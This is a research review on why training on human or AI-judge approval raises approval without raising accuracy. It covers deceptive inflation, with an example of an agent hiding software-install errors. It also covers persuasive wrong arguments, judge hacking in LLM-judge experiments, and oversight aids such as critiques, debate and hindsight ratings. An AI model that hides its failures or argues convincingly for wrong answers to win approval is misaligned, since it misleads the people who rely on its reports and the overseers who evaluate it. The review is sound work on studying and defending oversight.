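If no model both looks best and is best, the best-looking model has a higher apparent value and a lower actual value than the truly best one, so both sides of the equation are larger for it. Evaluators must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call greater overestimation "deceptive inflation" and reduced underestimation "overjustification", which means that the model sacrifices real value to make a good impression. Neither definition refers to intent.

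Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs software and can suppress its error messages. Suppose an open failure scores −5, a hidden failure scores −8, and skipping the installation scores 0. If an evaluator thinks a fraction p of blank logs conceal a failure and the rest come from skipped installations, they value a blank log at −8p. Hiding the error looks better than failing openly whenever p is below 5/8. At p = 25%, the evaluator scores each hidden failure at −2 instead of −8. In the researchers' simulations, which used a synthetic evaluator and different numbers, the agent stopped hiding errors at the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

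Overjustification arises when the evaluator is too suspicious of an agent that reports nothing. The agent then prints a long, detailed log that the user would rather not read, because the evaluator might otherwise think it skipped a task it had completed.

The identity connects directly to the error measures on yes-or-no tasks. If a correct output is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and evaluators simply accept or reject, it becomes

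wrong outputs accepted − correct outputs rejected = approval − accuracy

In the middle column of the worked example, approval minus accuracy (83 − 75) equals wrong outputs accepted minus correct outputs rejected (15.5 − 7.5). So if approval rises and accuracy doesn't, people must be accepting more wrong outputs or rejecting fewer correct ones. Rejecting fewer correct outputs would be an improvement, and only data can show how much each contributes. In Wen and colleagues' comparison with the general reward, most of the change came from people accepting more wrong answers.

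The theorem compares the trained model with the best possible one, while the experiments compare it with the initial model. The proof also covers the comparison with the initial model if the trained model looks better but is actually worse. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same record and that the evaluator can't look any further. A person with three minutes and a full story is in a similar position, except that more time would reveal more of the story.

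The gap disappears if evaluators know exactly how the model behaves and reason perfectly from what they see. Their estimates are then right on average, so maximizing apparent value is the same as maximizing actual value. In the software example, they would know what fraction of blank logs hide a failure and discount them accordingly. Lang and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, but it suggests why training is a problem for human judges in particular. People learn what to expect from outputs they have already seen, and training changes the outputs, as it did for the programmers making quick checks in Wen and colleagues' study.

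Developers could instead account for the evaluator's limited view when they fit the reward. In four small test cases where standard RLHF chose the wrong behaviour, this method found the best behaviour in three. The method requires a precise description of what the evaluator believes, and even then the preferences may fit several different goals. For example, an evaluator who cannot tell a clean success from a success with suppressed error messages gives no information about which is better.

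### Where the selection argument fails

Reweighting multiplies probabilities, so it can't produce a mistake that the initial model never makes. A more practical limit is that it makes missed errors more common only when they covary positively with reward. If the people or models that assign the reward check more carefully than later evaluators do, subtle errors may earn low rewards, and training will then reduce the mistakes those evaluators would miss. The reward model in Chandna and colleagues' rerun may have worked this way.

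In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) asserts that the covariance is positive whenever the reward inherits the raters' bias, and concludes that optimization drifts toward cases where feedback is unreliable. But his formula reweights prompts, which users choose, rather than outputs, so it doesn't describe what RLHF does to a model's answers.

The covariance can also change as training proceeds. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs:

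| Output | Initial probability | Quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare "hack" | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

At first, reward and quality rise together because the hack is too rare to have much effect, so a test early in training would suggest that the reward works. Under the reweighting formula, average quality climbs from 0.74 to about 0.86 at a β near 30, then falls, passing 0.65 at a β of 160 and approaching 0.4 as the hack comes to dominate the outputs.

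*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is independent of quality and extreme values of both are rare enough, true quality keeps rising as optimization pressure increases. If extreme errors are too common, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the initial model and being no better. The scores of two open reward models looked more like the first case. However, Kwa and colleagues note that independence seems to fail in practice. It certainly fails for a reward that overrates subtle mistakes, because the size of its error depends on whether the output is wrong.

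The formula also doesn't fully describe real networks. An oracle reward gives every wrong output to a prompt the same score, so the covariance among wrong outputs is zero and exact reweighting would leave the false positive rate for that prompt unchanged. This fits Wen and colleagues' oracle run, where the rate rose much less. It does not fit Kirchner and colleagues' math experiment, which also used an oracle reward, unless harder problems or wrongful rejections account for the extra errors.

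The mismatch likely arises because a network cannot adjust each output separately, so when it learns a habit that accompanies correct answers, the habit can spread to wrong ones. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with a more general covariance law, known in evolutionary biology as the Price equation. For any fixed property of outputs, the change in its average over a training step equals its covariance with w, an output's new probability divided by its old one. The law doesn't assume that training follows the ideal formula, because w is defined by the actual change in probability.

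In one test, researchers trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions in which the user suggested an answer. The reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When they were right a quarter of the time or less, it did not. The covariance estimates closely matched the measured change. So a model can learn to repeat people's mistakes from a reward that contains no human error, if deferring to people is usually rewarded in training.

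Preference data make such side effects harder to avoid. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) point out in *Alignment Tampering* that a comparison shows which of two outputs people prefer but not why, so a bias that tends to accompany good answers is rewarded along with them. The Price equation can measure such a shift between two checkpoints of a training run, but it cannot forecast one because w is known only after the update.

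## How much of the measured rise comes from hard-to-judge outputs?

In the story half of Wen and colleagues' experiment, people from one pool judged the same wrong answers to the same questions, with the same three-minute limit. They accepted those answers about 24 percentage points more often when the trained model supplied the argument. If neither the people nor the questions account for the rise, all of it comes from outputs that people judge badly.

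Saying that outputs are hard to judge explains little, because an output can be hard to judge in two ways. It can lack the clues that would expose its mistake, either because it is difficult to follow or because it doesn't contain the kinds of errors people look for. Evaluators then rely on their own knowledge and guess at the rest. Or it can mislead them with convincing reasons, so that they choose the wrong answer more often than they would without reading any output.

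### Evaluators, questions and the number of mistakes

Weaker evaluators or less effort cannot explain much of the rise. The same pool of evaluators judged both models on randomly assigned questions, most evaluators' individual error rates rose, and they spent at least as long on the trained model's outputs. Evaluators didn't know which model had produced an output, so they couldn't trust one model more for its reputation. They could still react to an output's style, but that would be an effect of the output itself.

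The matched subset removes changes in the mix of questions as a cause. It does this almost completely for the story questions, because both models defended the same wrong option. The subset could still consist of questions that are unusually hard to judge, which would raise both models' rates. That is less likely here than with a stronger model, because Chandna and colleagues found that the models had not received most of the story and usually gave the same letter. Their mistakes therefore depended largely on which letter was correct.

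The match is looser on code because some of the trained model's wrong programs were closer to working. Comparing only pairs of programs that pass similar shares of the tests would show how much of the 18.3-point rise this difference explains, but Wen and colleagues do not report this.

Little of the rise came from the model making more mistakes. Under the general reward, the trained model gave 1.8 more wrong answers per 100 than the initial model, while people accepted 9.3 more wrong answers per 100. At an acceptance rate of 70%, the extra mistakes explain about 1.3 of those 9.3, or a seventh. Under the other two rewards, correctness did not fall, so extra mistakes explain none of the rise.

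### Worse than a coin toss

An evaluator who guessed at random between the two story options would accept half of the wrong answers. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted 65.1% when the model had been trained with the task-specific reward and 70.2% when it had been trained with the general reward. If each figure comes from about 100 judgments, the margin of error is about 9 points, so both are clearly above 50%. Confusion alone would not produce this, so something pushed the evaluators toward the wrong option, most likely the argument they had just read.

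Two details strengthen the case. The evaluators could read the story, which should have helped them do better than chance. "Unsure" also counted as a rejection, so evaluators who took a side accepted an even larger share of the wrong answers.

The weak point is the assumption that people who cannot tell whether an answer is correct will split evenly between accepting and rejecting it, since some may accept by default. Some questions may mislead people even without a model, because the wrong option was the one that earlier readers had most often chosen by mistake.

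A constant tendency to accept answers cannot explain the rise, since the same pool accepted only 41.0% and 46.7% of these answers when the initial model argued for them. But readers could often tell that something was wrong from the initial model's contradictions and irrelevant quotations. If people accept an answer whenever they see no flaw in the argument for it, removing the visible flaws raises acceptance even when the new argument persuades nobody.

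Knowing how often evaluators accept the same wrong answers with no argument would separate the two effects. Wen and colleagues did not measure this, so the table uses three assumed rates. Each cell splits the rise in points into the part from losing the initial model's giveaways and the part from active persuasion.

| Wrong option chosen with no argument | Task-specific reward (41.0% → 65.1%) | General reward (46.7% → 70.2%) |
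|---|---|---|
| 40% | giveaways −1.0, persuasion 25.1 | giveaways −6.7, persuasion 30.2 |
| 50% | giveaways 9.0, persuasion 15.1 | giveaways 3.3, persuasion 20.2 |
| 60% | giveaways 19.0, persuasion 5.1 | giveaways 13.3, persuasion 10.2 |

A negative number means that even the initial model's arguments were more convincing than no argument. At 50%, persuasion makes up 63% of the rise under the task-specific reward and 86% under the general one. At 60%, its share falls to 21% and 43%. People with the story and three minutes should do at least as well as chance, which makes the upper rows more plausible. But sampling error alone could move the 15.1-point figure anywhere between about 6 and 24 points.

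*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) did include the missing condition, but on a different task. Participants judged whether claims about Wikipedia topics were true or false. The claims came from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool readers. One group of 16 saw only the claims, and another group of 16 also saw a paragraph in which ChatGPT gave a verdict and explained it. ChatGPT worked from retrieved Wikipedia passages, and 78% of its verdicts were right.

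ChatGPT's explanations moved people toward its verdict whether that verdict was right or wrong. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, reading an explanation that argued for the wrong verdict lowered people's accuracy from 49% to 35%. On the claims it got right, reading the explanation raised their accuracy from 61% to 87%.

The 14-point drop is the kind of persuasion that the story experiment could only suggest, but it is not a firm number, because each participant saw only four or five claims with a wrong explanation and the drop is about 1.7 times its standard error. Some participants found the explanations convincing, especially when the explanations quoted the passages, even if the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. Others knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT, which would incline them to accept any fluent paragraph. Palta and colleagues' plausibility ratings suggest the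 same, since a wrong answer was rated more plausible with an argument for it than on its own.

Rejections of correct answers provide a check that doesn't depend on the 50% benchmark. If the trained model's arguments had only been harder to follow, people would have guessed more and so rejected more correct answers. Under the general reward, these rejections fell by about 2 per 100, which is good evidence that harder arguments were not the main cause in that comparison. The fall doesn't distinguish persuasion from the loss of giveaways, because both make people accept more answers, whether correct or wrong. Under the task-specific reward, rejections of correct answers rose by about 5 per 100 if accuracy stayed level. Harder arguments may therefore have added to the errors there, though guessing alone would not have raised acceptance of wrong answers to 65%.

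The argument from chance fails for code because evaluators accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs after training, slightly less than the 50% expected from guessing. Programs also don't come with arguments for their own correctness. A simpler explanation fits the rise from 29.6%, which is that wrong programs used to fail the first test an evaluator tried and later passed all of them. An evaluator who accepts a program because it passed four tests is relying on real but weak evidence.

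Tangled code may have added to the effect by forcing people to rely on those tests. But if unreadability had been the only cause, people should also have rejected more correct programs, and the number they rejected hardly changed if correctness stayed level. Harder-to-read code may have raised that number while cleaner test results lowered it by about the same amount.

### When the reward is correctness alone

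When Wen and colleagues trained a model with an oracle reward, the false positive rate rose much less. Side effects that any reinforcement learning on these tasks would share, such as a drift in style, can therefore explain only part of the original rise. Chandna and colleagues suspected that the 384-token limit made programs denser. If the oracle run kept that limit, the limit alone did not mislead people, since evaluators judged that model's programs with more confidence and better calibration.

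Kirchner and colleagues also rewarded only correctness, yet their evaluators became slower and less accurate. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because their accuracy figures combine false positives with false negatives, while Wen and colleagues report the false positive rate separately. Suppose that evaluators of 100 solutions first accept 8 wrong ones and reject 7 correct ones, and later accept 8 wrong ones and reject 21 correct ones. Their total errors nearly double, from 15 to 29, while the false positive rate stays the same.

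Accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, which fits this explanation. On those problems, a correct final number is more likely to follow from muddled working, and rejecting such a solution counts as an evaluator error.

The two rewards also covered different amounts of the text. For code, the tests run the program that evaluators read, so the reward depends on every line that affects the test results. In the math experiment, the reward depended only on the final number. Apart from a small penalty for moving away from the initial model, nothing kept the working readable, and it became unreadable over thousands of training steps.

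Training on correctness can therefore make outputs harder to judge, but it doesn't reward a wrong answer for being convincing. Harder-to-judge outputs could still account for some of the rise under approval-like rewards. The oracle run would be the natural way to estimate how much, but evaluators marked many of its story answers "unsure", which also lowered the false positive rate.

### A judge that cannot tire

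Using a language model as the judge makes the experiment cleaner, because the model doesn't get tired or learn from earlier items, and researchers can apply an identical copy to the outputs from before and after training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026; not the Zhou who led the *Nature* study) used grade-school math problems with known answers. A Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each training question and judged them without seeing the solution. DPO then made the answers it had accepted more likely and those it had rejected less likely.

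Zhou required a short answer format that suppressed the model's reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many wrong answers to study. A frozen copy of the original four-billion-parameter model was the judge in the before-and-after comparison. On 128 test questions, its false positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89, while the policy's accuracy only moved from 30.5% to 29.9%. The rate rose from 0.44 to 0.93 with an eight-billion-parameter model and from 0.60 to 0.89 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

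The design rules out tired or changing judges as the cause, and the number of wrong answers barely changed. After training, the accepted wrong answers were shorter, cleanly laid out and no harder to read, with mistakes in the arithmetic. When Zhou used the answer key as the reward and kept the data and algorithm the same, accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy changed by less than one point. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from preference training in general.

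Zhou then had other models judge the same answers to all 1,319 questions in the test set. The acceptance rates for correct answers can be calculated from the reported figures.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (the training judge) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 96.4% → 96.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 58.5% → 83.3% | 94.5% → 93.5% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 56.9% → 76.6% | 94.6% → 93.1% |
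| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76.4% → 91.8% | 97.1% → 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48.0% → 56.8% | 75.0% → 65.0% |

The policy had never trained against the last four judges, yet all of them accepted more of its mistakes after training. Unlike the rest, the Llama judge accepted more wrong answers but fewer correct ones, as would be expected if it found the two harder to tell apart.

The Qwen and Gemma judges show why the lean toward accepting matters. They accept nearly every correct answer and most wrong ones, so they accept by default, including wrong answers with no visible flaw. A 90% acceptance rate from such a judge doesn't show that anything persuaded it. If people under time pressure accept 65% or 70% of answers by default, the argument from chance fails for the same reason.

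Zhou also reproduced the inflation without any training. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and the same model judged them. With one program per problem, it approved about 47%, and 27% passed the hidden tests. When the judge picked its favourite of the 16, approval rose to about 88% but correctness only to 29%. The judge must therefore have approved at least 83% of the wrong programs it selected. Selection only chooses among existing programs, so in this case the whole rise comes from favouring outputs that the judge already misjudged.

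When Zhou repeated the math experiment with a Gemma model in five runs that differed only in random seed, the judge's pass rate rose significantly in three runs and did not rise in the other two. Wen and colleagues report on only one trained model for each reward, so their figures may also reflect chance variation between training runs, which the margins of error for the evaluators do not cover.

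### Answering before judging

The most useful part of Zhou's work for separating difficulty from influence is a change to the judge's procedure. Suppose a judge works out its own answer independently and accepts the shown answer only if the two match. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so

false positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those problems

The four-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge solved about 93% of the problems by itself, so if it judged answers by solving the problems independently, it should accept at most about 7% of wrong answers. When Zhou instructed it to solve each problem itself and reject the answer if uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers, about ten times that ceiling. The answer it was shown must have influenced its verdict.

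Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one shown. On the same problems and wrong answers, the same judge's false positive rate fell to 1.2%, and its own answers were right 97% of the time. The judge was well able to catch these mistakes, so difficulty in the ordinary sense explains almost none of its errors. When a judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer, the false positive rate on the full test set was 1.2% before training and 1.0% after. When such a judge provided the training reward, it accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs.

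Answering first only helps a judge that can do the task. On the coding problems, it reduced the eight-billion-parameter judge's inflation (approval minus correctness) from 37.8 to 22.7 points. It slightly increased the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's inflation, from 58.8 to 63.7 points, because the problems were too hard for that judge and most of its own solutions were wrong.

On a question with two options, people who aren't influenced by the model accept a wrong answer exactly as often as they would get the question wrong by themselves. Evaluators accepted wrong answers 65.1% and 70.2% of the time, so either the trained model's arguments influenced them, or unaided people with the story would have been right only about 35% and 30% of the time. Influence is the more believable explanation, but nobody measured how well those evaluators did unaided.

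### The same training against different judges

How much the false positive rate rises also depends on the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school math against eight LLM judges. Each judge saw a problem and a solution, and the reward was its estimate of how likely the final answer was to be correct. Wang set each judge's cutoff to accept 80% of correct answers at the start and kept it fixed. The table gives the results for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters.

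| Judge | False positive rate at the start | In training steps 101 to 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 45% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 43% | 99% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% |

Larger judges were more robust within each family, but even the best judge's false positive rate almost tripled. Across families, judges of similar size differed widely, with those of seven or eight billion parameters ending at false positive rates from 47% to 89%. Because Wang trained against each judge separately, these differences reflect both the judge's own weakness and how much the training exploited it.

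Zhou's data don't show whether the model gets the same questions wrong before and after training, since a flat accuracy rate doesn't guarantee it. Wang looked separately at 324 problems that both models got wrong in every initial attempt. The judges' false positives rose about as much on this fixed set as on all problems, so a change in the mix of questions did not cause the rise.

Obscurity explains little of why the judges accepted wrong answers. Among 220 wrong-looking answers that they had accepted, Wang found a faulty plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. One of these, accepted by the strongest Qwen judge, correctly gives 5 pictures for Randy, 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but adds them up to 31 instead of 41. In every comparison except the one with the smallest judge, the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones.

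The model already made mistakes of this kind before training. For a problem whose answer was 12,000, it wrote a short, fluent solution ending in 14,500, and the three-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted it. A later wrong answer to the same problem scored about twice as high. This fits the covariance argument that training makes the highest-scoring existing mistakes more common.

Flat accuracy does not prove that a flawed reward misdirected a model's training, because a short run may fail to teach a weak model anything even with a correct reward. Wang's control run used the answer key as the reward. Early in training, the accuracy of the models' randomly sampled answers rose under both the judges' rewards and the answer key. Most of this rise was "sharpening", in which a model's random samples concentrate on the answer it was already most likely to give. Accuracy on those most likely answers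 hardly changed at first. By step 150, the answer key had raised it by 5.4 points for the larger model but by only 2.2 points for the smaller one, which is within the margin of error.

Sharpening could also increase human error. Random samples contain more careless mistakes than a model's most likely answer, and those mistakes help people reject wrong outputs. Any training that sharpens a model could remove some of them, whatever the reward. Zhou found no such effect on the judge in the control with the answer key. Wang logged the judges' scores during the equivalent runs but does not report how many wrong answers they accepted.

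### From LLM judges to people

The LLM experiments are better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of its effect in people. In the main runs, the judge also supplied the reward, so training could exploit that judge's particular weaknesses. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had no part in the training, so the model could fool them only to the extent that they shared the reward's weaknesses. Judges that a model never trained against are a closer comparison to these evaluators.

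The results for those judges vary. In Zhou's experiment, their false positive rates rose by 9 to 25 points, close to the 18 to 24 points that Wen and colleagues found in people. Wang had a Llama model judge the accepted mistakes from the Qwen runs. Mistakes that fooled the two stronger Qwen judges partly fooled it too, but those that fooled the weakest judge had almost no effect on it. A model trained against a poor judge may learn to make errors that only that judge would miss and that people might find obvious.

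People could also search the story or run a program, while Wang's judges answered yes or no without any reasoning. But the Qwen judge could solve nearly all of Zhou's problems, and a programmer with ten minutes often cannot solve a competition problem, so answering first would help the programmer much less than it helped the judge.

Zhou's accuracy was also unusually low by design. Approval can exceed accuracy by no more than the share of wrong answers, and the gap was only 8.6 points in a run where the model reasoned freely and started from 84% accuracy. But 54% of the remaining wrong answers still passed the judge after that run, so a capable model can have a small gap even when its mistakes are easy to accept.

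### Measuring the share

No study reports what percentage of the rise comes from persuasion, from the loss of obvious signs of error, or from unreadable outputs. For the story questions, the evidence suggests that persuasion accounts for a large part of the rise, probably more than half if unaided readers do at least as well as chance. For code, the loss of visible failures is the better-supported cause, and nobody has measured how much tangled code adds to the rise.

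A human study could measure the shares by showing different groups the same wrong options from the matched subset under four conditions:

- **No argument:** the story, the question and the two options, which gives the rate at which people choose the wrong option unaided.
- **Initial model:** an ordinary argument from the model before training.
- **Selected:** the argument that the training reward scores highest among 16 that the initial model wrote for the same option.
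- **Trained model:** an argument from the model after training.

The share from persuasion is the trained-model rate minus the no-argument rate, divided by the trained-model rate minus the initial-model rate. If people accept the arguments in the selected condition as often as the trained model's, training only had to favour what the initial model could already write. If they accept them less often, training produced something that choosing among 16 arguments could not.

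The groups should be separate, because evaluators who answer a question before reading the argument may judge the argument differently, as Zhou's judge did. The study should also report "unsure" as its own category and include correct answers, to distinguish persuasion from general leniency. Another group could judge arguments from a model trained with an oracle reward, to measure side effects of the training itself.

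To remove obscurity from code, researchers can rewrite each wrong program in a clear layout without changing what it does. Poor readability was a large part of the problem if people then catch many more mistakes, but not if the rewritten programs still pass evaluators' tests and win approval.

Estimating each difference to within 5 points would take about 750 independent judgments per condition. At three minutes per judgment, judging only wrong answers in four conditions would take about 150 hours, as much time as Wen and colleagues' whole study. Including an equal number of correct answers would bring the total to about 300 hours.

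## Does the error rate fall when evaluators get more time, information or help?

Researchers have tried to reduce evaluators' mistakes by giving them more time, better evidence, model-written criticism or a second opinion. The results also help identify what causes the mistakes. If people stop accepting a wrong answer once they have an hour to check it, the time limit was the cause. If they still accept it, either the answer would fool anyone with their skills or the aid was poor, so a failed aid is less informative than a successful one.

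### Time, practice and experience

Time should matter most on the story questions, where Wen and colleagues' evaluators had only three minutes. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people five minutes for each of 100 QuALITY questions with four answer options. The four people whose results they analysed were right 48.6% of the time, and a confidence-weighted vote among them was right 50.0% of the time. Teams of readers without a time limit reach about 93.5%. Since voting hardly helped the hurried readers, most of the gap probably comes from reading time. The gap may be slightly overstated, because untimed readers also set the gold labels.

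Readers differ in how much time they need. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth participant who scored 89% working alone within the same five minutes, apparently by reading very fast.

Code reviewers can miss many bugs even when they have more time. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each review, five times the limit in Wen and colleagues' study. They still caught far fewer planted bugs than a language model did. The researchers think this was mainly because people made fewer comments, and then because they didn't know particular libraries well enough and some bugs were difficult. More time alone would not have given them the missing knowledge. Experience didn't help much with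 the assertions in Kaufman and colleagues' study either.

Practice on the task seems to help more. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Unassisted raters from the same pool improved from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and third waves of the study.

Time spent on research can also strengthen a mistaken belief. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, let people look up the claims in GPT-4's long answers online. People were more confident in the answers after doing so, even when the answers were wrong. When checking an answer they have already read, people can easily search for support and stop once they find some, instead of looking for the truth.

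### Evidence without a verdict

Bowman and colleagues' participants also answered story questions with a chatbot that had the text, still within five minutes. Their individual accuracy rose to 76.8%. Their combined accuracy rose to 86.0%, which closed 36 points of the 43-point gap between hurried and untimed teams. The chatbot alone scored 59.2%, or 66.9% with its best prompting method. Participants mostly used it to find quotations, which they then checked in the story, so the chatbot saved them reading time more than it replaced their judgment.

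The help sometimes misled people into accepting confident false claims. Even when their combined vote was at maximum confidence, 12% of the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the other half of the experiment, which used exam questions, and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. They suspect that participants answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, which would produce the same pattern.

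Jain and colleagues separated the effect of evidence from that of advice. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output. They compared the groups on 280 sentences for which the checker had low confidence and was less accurate than people.

Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were right on 79.3% of the sentences that the checker had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. On the sentences it had misjudged, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the checker was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided ones when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.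 By the third wave, when raters had more practice, evidence alone no longer helped, and the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

The most recent large study found the same trade-off with newer models. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, plans by AI agents and possible lies by models. In one condition, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet offered three candidate answers in random order, with short reasons. In another, a Gemini model split the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Committees of three people decided each item.

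| | No help | Three candidate answers | Task in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where Claude Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |
| Unsafe plans accepted as safe | 10.3% | 18.8% | 15.1% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors and approved more unsafe plans. The conditions were not compared in a randomized experiment, so other differences between them may explain part of the change. On two of the datasets, the assistants also lacked the web search that the models had when tested alone. Still, listing a correct alternative beside the model's preferred but wrong answer helped surprisingly little. On two datasets where this happened, people who chose from the list picked the correct alternative only 11% and 16% of the time, although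 they were not told which answer the model preferred.

### Critiques and their false alarms

A critique gives evaluators reasons to reject an output, so it should lower the false positive rate more directly than a suggested answer. McAleese and colleagues tested this with CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model that comments on quoted passages of an answer. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and described each one, so the researchers knew which bugs a good review should find. Other contractors then compared critiques without knowing their source.

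CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did. On bugs ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the models also reported far more nonexistent bugs and trivial problems than people. Some reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments, deleting some and occasionally adding their own. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and had fewer false alarms, though still more than those of people working alone.

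McAleese and colleagues measured the quality of reviews, not whether reviewers then accepted or rejected the code, so their results do not give an evaluation error rate. False alarms could offset much of the gain from critiques. In an invented example, 40 of 100 programs are wrong, and unaided evaluators accept 20 of these and reject 6 of the 60 correct ones. With critiques, they accept only 10 wrong programs but reject 15 correct ones. The false positive rate halves, from 50% to 25%, but total mistakes fall only from 26 to 25.

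The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called flawless, mostly on tasks other than coding. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the critic chose which answers to question and some reviewers may have believed a false alarm. But people could probably recognize many of the mistakes the first raters missed once someone pointed them out.

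### One adviser or two

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. An evaluator who sees only one argument may not notice what it leaves out, as happened with the Belphins, but the opposing model has an incentive to point out the omission.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on two-option QuALITY questions. The debaters could read the story and the human judges could not, but a tool marked quotations that matched the text. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after hearing a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. People who saw only the question and the two options scored 60%. Letting judges question the debaters did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the gain over a single adviser came from the opposing argument. When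 judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the model defending the correct answer had chosen poor quotations.

Two later studies used claims about the real world. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser barely changed, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. That small average change combined large movements in both directions. In 140 sessions, people started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, and they kept the right answer in only 49.3% of those sessions. This is one of the field's more direct measurements of persuasion, and it suggests that one fluent adviser can lead many people away from a correct answer.

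Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, repeated the comparison with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and unfamiliar technologies such as mirror life. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a single adviser. The improvement is statistically significant, but the debate group happened to start ten points lower. Judging by the percentages, the groups had roughly 90 and 80 people, too few to distinguish their final scores with confidence.

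Whether debate helps depends on the judge and the format. Jain and colleagues' one-round version neither helped nor harmed their raters. Recchia and colleagues found that showing arguments for both answers helped people when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall. Carro and colleagues tested LLM judges and found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Results with LLM judges matter because training at scale would mostly rely on them.

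### Judging after the outcome is known

Evaluators cannot catch some mistakes at the time they give a rating. A customer who asks a shop's chatbot whether a television has 8K resolution cannot check the answer by thinking longer, but will find out after taking the television home. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed collecting feedback at that later point. During training, a language model simulates what the customer would do and what would follow, and the evaluator rates the conversation after seeing this outcome. The simulation does not depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes.

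The researchers used DPO to train two versions of Llama-3-8B as shopping assistants, one on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given with hindsight. Llama-3.1-70B stood in for customers and supplied both sets of ratings. They then recruited 200 people, 100 for each assistant, across ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement, asked the assistant about features and prices, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to return the product.

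| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

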